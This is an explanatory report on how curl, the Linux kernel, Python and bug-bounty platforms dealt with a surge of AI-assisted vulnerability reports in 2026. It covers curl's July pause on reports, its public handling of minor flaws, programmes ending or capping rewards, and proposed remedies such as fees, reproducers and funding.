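On 15 June Stenberg announced the *curl summer of bliss* (2026). From 1 July until the morning of 3 August, curl would accept no vulnerability reports, on HackerOne or by email. The project also delayed its next release by two weeks. People could still file ordinary bug reports, and customers with paid support contracts would get their usual service. Anyone else with an emergency could buy a contract or wait for the team to read their report in August.

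A user of the Privacy Guides forum called the July pause a terrible idea in *Curl summer of bliss (curl will not process security vulnerabilities in July)* (2026). The user argued that by announcing it two weeks ahead, curl was telling attackers when to look for flaws that nobody would fix. The rules for organisations that issue their own CVEs were also an obstacle, because they require an answer within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the CVE system could step in if necessary, but it never had to.

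In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days. They took time off, reviewed neglected contributions and worked on parts of curl they had left alone. One person sent a report to Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. No company bought a support contract because of the pause, so he concluded that commercial users were not worried. They may equally have expected the maintainers to keep helping them for free.

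The team had expected a pile of reports in August. The first arrived within half an hour of reopening, but only seven came that week, one of them a real vulnerability, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. A month of reports at the spring rate would have been more than 30. The relief did not last, and by mid-September curl had 20 CVEs waiting for publication. Stenberg admitted that nobody can yet say whether the pause helped any attackers, but said it would surprise him.

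### Minor flaws in public

Over the weekend of 17 October and the days that followed, curl received about ten reports a day. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* that he spent most of the week sorting through them. The team decided to stop handling LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities in private from 26 October. Reporters now post them on curl's public bug tracker, and only HIGH and CRITICAL flaws go through HackerOne.

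A maintainer first labels each public report for assessment, and anyone may comment. The team then changes the label to NONE, LOW or MEDIUM, and will reconsider if someone objects with a good argument. It adds a fix to the code as soon as one works. The draft advisory is also public, but the CVE database entry appears only with the next release, perhaps several weeks later (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

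In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) conceded that handling minor vulnerabilities publicly would not reduce the work on any single report, but he hoped more people would share it. He also wanted the researchers who searched curl's fixes for mistakes after every release to start doing so before each release.

The drawback is that attackers can also read the reports. Before this policy, the public fixes for minor flaws did not mention security, so attackers had to work out what each change was for, but now they can see it from the label. Stenberg called this unfortunate but saw no way round it, so he limited the policy to flaws that are "not terrible". Some people feared that a researcher would post a HIGH severity flaw publicly by mistake. Stenberg thought this unlikely because reporters almost never understate what they have found.

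Stenberg had considered dismissing LOW-severity flaws altogether. But the CVE system has an appeals process, and if curl refuses to give a real vulnerability a number, someone else will assign one. He could still be stricter about what counted as a real vulnerability. AI tools were combining libcurl's many options in sequences that no application was ever likely to use, and he saw no benefit to users in publishing a CVE for each oddity they found. In June curl won its first dispute over a refused CVE, which gave it some reason to think it could apply a stricter standard, though Stenberg found the process opaque.

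By 14 November, people had submitted more than 50 reports under the new policy, according to *[Daniel's week] November 14, 2026*. It is too early to tell whether outsiders are taking on much of the assessment.

The maintainers also had to limit the time they spent reviewing code. In the autumn, contributors began sending many more pull requests (proposed code changes) made with AI. Some were poor, and some came with long AI-written explanations. Stenberg suspected that contributors pasted these in because they did not understand their own changes. In October curl limited everyone to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they used AI. This slows down reliable contributors too. Stenberg still welcomed the newcomers. He wrote in December that curl would include work by more authors in 2026 than in any earlier year, and he credited AI with much of their confidence.

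### "Ignore the slop"

When Stenberg spoke publicly about the flood of reports, people who objected to AI on ethical grounds often told him to ignore the slop. He replied on 22 October in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that every one of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. He would not call them slop, because they were typically accurate, though much too long. Invented reports, he said, had been "practically gone" since the spring.

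Stenberg accepted that people could object to AI. But a vulnerability endangers users no matter how someone found it, and he thought that pretending otherwise would betray them. No law obliges an open-source project to fix its flaws, but curl has a reputation for quality to protect, and several of its developers, including Stenberg, sell support to customers who pay partly for secure releases.

Two days earlier he had written that he meant to decline more of the reported vulnerabilities because they did not hurt any users. But the team can't tell which ones are harmless until someone has read the reports.

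## Other projects' experience and the dispute over who should pay for checking

Python pays nothing for vulnerability reports, yet its maintainers were receiving AI slop by the end of 2024. Seth Larson, who works on security for the Python Software Foundation and helps triage reports for several open-source projects, warned about the problem on 3 December that year in *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024). Some of the reports came from chatbots, others from spurious scanner results or from people who had not thought critically about what they were sending.

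Larson wanted maintainers to treat many of these reports as if they were malicious. Money might explain the slop at curl, he said in IT Brew's *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects* (2025), but Python had no bounty "and yet we still get some". He thought the senders wanted to get credit for finding a bug with as little effort as possible. He doubted that any technical fix would work on a large scale and proposed shaming the senders, as Stenberg later did.

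The Linux kernel's maintainers had much the same experience as curl's. Willy Tarreau, a long-time kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), recalls that the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week in about 2024. Over the next year the number rose to around ten a week, and the whole increase was AI slop. From the start of 2026 the list received five to ten reports a day, but most were now correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Every day, two people would report the same bug after finding it with similar tools, which had never happened before.

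### Paid programmes in 2026

Companies that ran bounties fared worse in the spring. Submissions to Bugcrowd more than quadrupled within three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of poor quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Bugcrowd's own post, *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, gives a slightly different figure, a 334% increase in the triage queue. A queue contains only unchecked reports, so it can grow much faster than submissions do. For example, if triagers clear 1,000 reports a week and usually have 300 waiting, a one-third rise in submissions would more than quadruple the queue in three weeks.

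Google also tightened its programme for the open-source software it publishes. For certain tiers of project, it would now require better proof, such as a crash reproduced in OSS-Fuzz, its automated testing service, or a fix the project had already merged. On 20 March, CSO Online (2026) described this as a refusal to accept AI-generated submissions, but in the statement it quoted, Google asked only for stronger proof.

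The Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid curl's rewards, stopped accepting submissions at the end of March, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. It had awarded more than 1.5 million dollars since 2012, 80% of it to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. HackerOne explained that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and being able to fix them, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*. If Stenberg had kept curl's bounty, he would probably have lost its funding two months after the date he ended it.

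Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, had offered up to 10,000 dollars for a critical flaw. By 13 April it accepted only reports of flaws that reporters had reproduced themselves and could prove with screenshots. This apparently didn't help enough, and on 21 April Nextcloud announced on its HackerOne page that it had discontinued rewards. The next day it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended" and blamed the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It hopes to start paying again once it finds a reliable way to filter them.

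Apple kept its bounty but in June began limiting how many reports each researcher could have open at once. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, writes that the limit is secret and that researchers who reach it reportedly have to wait 30 days before filing again.

On 1 October, about six months after Google introduced a stronger proof requirement, its open-source programme, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027. The March rule had applied only to certain tiers, so its failure doesn't show that requiring proof from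 everyone would fail too.

### The April poll

In April 2026 Stenberg asked on Mastodon whether other projects, like curl, were getting more vulnerability reports and much better ones. *High-Quality Chaos* lists 27 other projects whose people said yes, including Firefox, Django, git, Ruby, Wireshark and the Linux kernel. Python was also on the list, 16 months after Larson's complaint.

Stenberg called the poll unscientific. It reached people who follow him, and maintainers who had noticed no change had little reason to answer. He also published no figures for individual projects. But Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, had described the same shift in March. He said in Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026) that the security teams of large open-source projects talk to each other often, and that all of them were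 seeing it.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a good report. In the spring, only 15–16% of curl's reports were vulnerabilities, so a bounty programme that received the same reports could truthfully have called most of them invalid. Stenberg called them high quality because many of the rest described real bugs. Google's complaint in March covered bugs with little security impact as well as hallucinations. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* reports that about a quarter of the 46,947 submissions across all of HackerOne's customers in March were valid and exploitable, a higher share than curl's.

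Definitions don't explain everything, though. Bugcrowd complained of thin evidence and templated write-ups, which sounds much more like the reports curl received in 2025 than those it received in 2026.

### Why curl's slop stopped

The end of curl's payments is the obvious explanation for its drop in slop, but Python and Firefox do not fit it well. Slop fell away in curl's first month without rewards, and the programmes that still complained about it in 2026 were paying or had only just stopped. However, Python attracted slop without offering any money, and Firefox is on Stenberg's list of projects with better reports despite having paid bounties for over two decades. Mozilla's *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* (2026) announced higher standards for quality and novelty in March, which may have kept some slop out of Firefox's programme.

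Better AI models would explain why so many projects noticed the change at about the same time. Tarreau dated it to the beginning of 2026, Kroah-Hartman to about a month before his interview in late March, and Stenberg to March. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then new, had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in initial testing, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Yet Bugcrowd's queue filled with poor reports in the same month that curl's reports improved, and Google was still receiving mostly invalid ones in the autumn. Better models evidently don't stop people from sending reports they haven't checked. In Briefly's *Linux kernel czar says AI bug reports aren't slop anymore*, Kroah-Hartman said that "nobody seems to know why" the change had happened, and suggested that either the tools had improved or more people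 had started to use them.

curl's move to GitHub explains little, since the slop stayed away after the return to HackerOne and the kernel saw the same improvement on its mailing list. It is possible that the move broke the habit of some regular senders, who then never came back, but nobody has shown this.

The people sending reports may also have changed. Ross McKerchar, head of information security at Sophos, a security company, told the Financial Times that bad reports came from amateurs trying out AI, experienced researchers misled by AI agents, and AI developers with fully automated systems for scanning and submitting. At open-source projects without bounties, a different group seems to have become important. Jeremy Stanley, a maintainer writing in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Stanley, 2026), said that most bug reports used to come from users who had run into a problem,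 but that the vast majority now came from researchers who wanted to make a name for themselves or promote an AI auditing service. A company promoting such a service has a reason to check its findings, because public mistakes are bad advertising, while an anonymous bounty hunter loses little by being wrong. But a desire for recognition doesn't guarantee good reports, since the slop Larson described also came from people who wanted credit.

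Better tools probably explain most of the good reports, since projects with and without bounties began receiving them at around the same time. The prospect of a reward probably explains many of the bad reports that paid programmes kept receiving. Nobody can say how much each factor contributed at curl, because within about a month the project ended its rewards, left HackerOne and returned to it, while the tools were also improving. Nextcloud could provide clearer evidence if it resumes its rewards without changing much else.

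### What each side spends

Stenberg's October 2026 slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. If a security engineer spent 30 minutes on each, checking them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including any fixes.

In that example, one company pays for both the scan and the more expensive checking, so it can decide whether the scan is worth it. In open source, the person who runs the scan can leave the checking to somebody else. According to GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source*, the sender may get the credit or a CVE to their name, while the maintainer is left with the work.

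Bugcrowd's post compares curl's false reports with invented citations in scientific papers, which get through because reviewers usually assume that cited works exist.

### Making the sender pay

People have repeatedly suggested to Stenberg that curl should charge for submitting a report. A fee would discourage people from sending reports that are unlikely to be right. As an invented example, suppose a bounty pays 500 dollars and someone submits chatbot output with a 2% chance of being right. Each report earns 10 dollars on average and takes almost no effort to produce, so it makes sense to send hundreds. With a 20-dollar fee, the sender would lose an average of 10 dollars per report, while a researcher who is right half the time would still make 230. A refundable deposit would be gentler, since those who were right would get it back.

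On daniel.haxx.se, Stenberg objected to charging reporters because taking payments from all over the world is complicated, and refunds and disputed charges would create more work. A fee would also put off some people with real findings. In LeadDev he added that a deposit goes against the openness of open source. The argument for a fee is much weaker now that curl pays nothing for reports, because even an excellent researcher would be paying to help. Deposits would also give reporters another reason to argue about whether something is a bug or a vulnerability. Stenberg did not rule out charging later, though.

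Reputation scores and bans don't burden honest reporters, at least in principle, but senders can open new accounts for free. Bugcrowd now demands proof of identity after ten consecutive invalid reports and suspends the sender for 30 days. It also limits how much new researchers can submit. These rules make it harder to start again under another name, but anyone can still send ten bad reports first. Checking those would take 15 person-hours at curl's lowest estimate of 1.5 per report. A platform can spread that work across many customers and recognise the sender at all of them, which a single project cannot do.

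Apple's cap has the advantage that nobody has to judge who is honest. It limits the damage any one person can do, however plausible their reports are. But it also penalises people who find many flaws. Bynario, a seven-person company in Milan, said that ChatGPT had helped it identify more than 50 potential flaws in macOS in three weeks, and it soon hit the limit. One of the reports it couldn't file described a flaw in Screen Sharing that could expose protected data in some configurations. Apple contacted the company after the Financial Times took up the story, and later fixed the flaw and credited Bynario's founder and two other researchers. According to 9to5Mac, Apple said that researchers "can easily request an increase" to the limit. Someone at Apple still has to read those requests, so the original problem remains on a smaller scale.

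### Paying less, or for different things

Ending rewards requires no ongoing effort. curl published a record number of CVEs in the year it stopped paying, so it has not obviously lost its good researchers. But curl is famous, and many AI companies want to demonstrate their tools on it. A little-known library offers researchers much less prestige, so it may be more likely to lose them if it stops paying.

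Google tried something in between for Chrome and Android. It raised the top reward for an attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones from 1 million to 1.5 million dollars, and cut most of the standard payments for Chrome (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Researchers pointed out to SecurityWeek that some Chrome rewards had fallen to a tenth of their previous size. Google still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than in 2025, when it paid a record 17.1 million dollars. This is a sensible response if AI has made ordinary flaws easy to find, but it is hard on hunters who made a living from them.

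HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, warned against rejecting AI-assisted reports outright and said the company had recently seen more such reports of higher quality. HackerOne sells tools for checking these reports, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but the experience of curl and the kernel supports it. Wordfence, which pays researchers a mid-six-figure sum each year for flaws in the WordPress publishing system and its add-ons, would have to turn away most of its reports if it banned AI. *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (Wordfence, 2026) reports that the share of Wordfence's submissions whose submitters said they had used AI rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66%.

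### What a reproducer settles

Bugcrowd considers proof before submission the most important remedy. It thinks no human should have to read a report that has no working reproducer, or nothing a machine can validate. Chrome's team now prefers short reports that contain only a reproducer and the files needed to check it. This would also help with the long reports that Larson complains about in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies*. He says they are the length of a blog post, have more than five headings, and take longer to judge than necessary, even when the flaw is real.

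A screenshot is easy to fake, and so was the debugger session in curl's HTTP/3 report. A program that the recipient can run is much better evidence of a bug. If it crashes the current version of the software, the bug exists and the stated input triggers it. A maintainer can run the same program after writing a patch to see whether the crash is gone. Such programs can also help identify duplicate reports, if two programs crash the software in the same place.

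A crash doesn't show that an attacker could cause it in practice. The reproducer might call a library in a way that no real application would, or start with access that an attacker wouldn't have. In May 2026, the Linux kernel's maintainers added a note to their documentation saying that most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary ones. The people who reported them did not know the kernel's threat model, its description of which attacks it should withstand, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026). Stanley similarly observed in July that hallucinations were fading and the bugs were real, but that most were of no practical use to an attacker. He conceded that a project's documentation is partly to blame if an AI can't work out what counts as a security violation, and doubted that any project had perfect documentation.

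Apple builds some of this judgement into the test. For certain kinds of attack, it places a "Target Flag" inside the system, which the researcher must capture to prove they have gained a particular level of access. Capturing the flag shows that the attack crosses a boundary Apple cares about, and Apple will process such a report even from someone it has suspended for sending unvalidated AI findings. But Apple can decide in advance where the boundaries are because it controls the whole device, while curl's boundaries often depend on the application that uses it.

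Many maintainers also want a fix. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, asked people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation and write a patch, to add something beyond what the tool did. But patches need checking too. When Kroah-Hartman asked an AI tool to find and fix problems in the kernel, it produced 60 patches. About a third were wrong, though they still pointed to fairly real problems, and the good ones needed some cleaning up. Google, which is developing its own system for automated patches, acknowledges in *From finding to fixing* that many projects have received AI-generated patches that weren't worth the effort of reviewing.

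### Using AI to check AI

AI could take over some of the triage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*, Torvalds said duplicates had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. A machine can compare reports cheaply. Bugcrowd uses AI to find duplicates, set priorities and send reports to the right people. It doesn't try to detect AI writing, because that produces too many false alarms and some of the best research now involves AI.

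Deciding whether a bug matters is harder to automate. In his October slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. If a reporter's model wrongly classifies a bug as a vulnerability, a similar model used by the project may well make the same mistake. A project that rejects reports automatically also still needs someone to check the rejected ones for real vulnerabilities.

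The sender can also do the checking. In *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe a pilot in which GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects, about 16 for each. This gives the work to the organisation that chose to run the scan, which probably has the resources to do it. However, such checking is voluntary. A company may do it to protect its reputation, but a stranger with a chatbot can send every finding unchecked.

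### Money for maintainers

On 17 March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI announced 12.5 million dollars in grants for open-source security. Several of them sell the models that people use to find flaws, so it is arguably fair that they pay. The money goes through two Linux Foundation initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, and both plan to help maintainers with triage and fixes (Linux Foundation, 2026).

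Alpha-Omega already pays for Larson's job. In *Join the Python Security Response Team* (2026), his employer, the Python Software Foundation, says volunteers and paid staff together published 16 vulnerability advisories in 2025, a record for Python's security team. A salaried person can learn a project well enough to make the judgements that a reproducer doesn't settle, and doesn't have to do it late at night after another job.

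The sum is small for the number of projects that might need it. Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke about helping hundreds of thousands of them. If just 100,000 projects shared the grants equally, each would get 125 dollars, which would pay for less than two hours of the engineer's time in the Contrast Security example. Kroah-Hartman said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem, though he expected the foundation's help with triage to be useful.

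Stanley thought the real shortage was of people who knew the projects well enough to assess reports in private. They were already busy, and an outside consultant couldn't quickly replace them. He wanted more contributors to take on boring everyday maintenance so that experienced members would have time for security. Money could pay for some of that work but would take a while to help.

Stenberg would like more companies that use curl to buy support contracts so that the project could employ more developers, but he doesn't expect much to change. He has admitted to being jealous of projects that shipped a terrible bug, because some of them received enough money afterwards to hire several full-time engineers.
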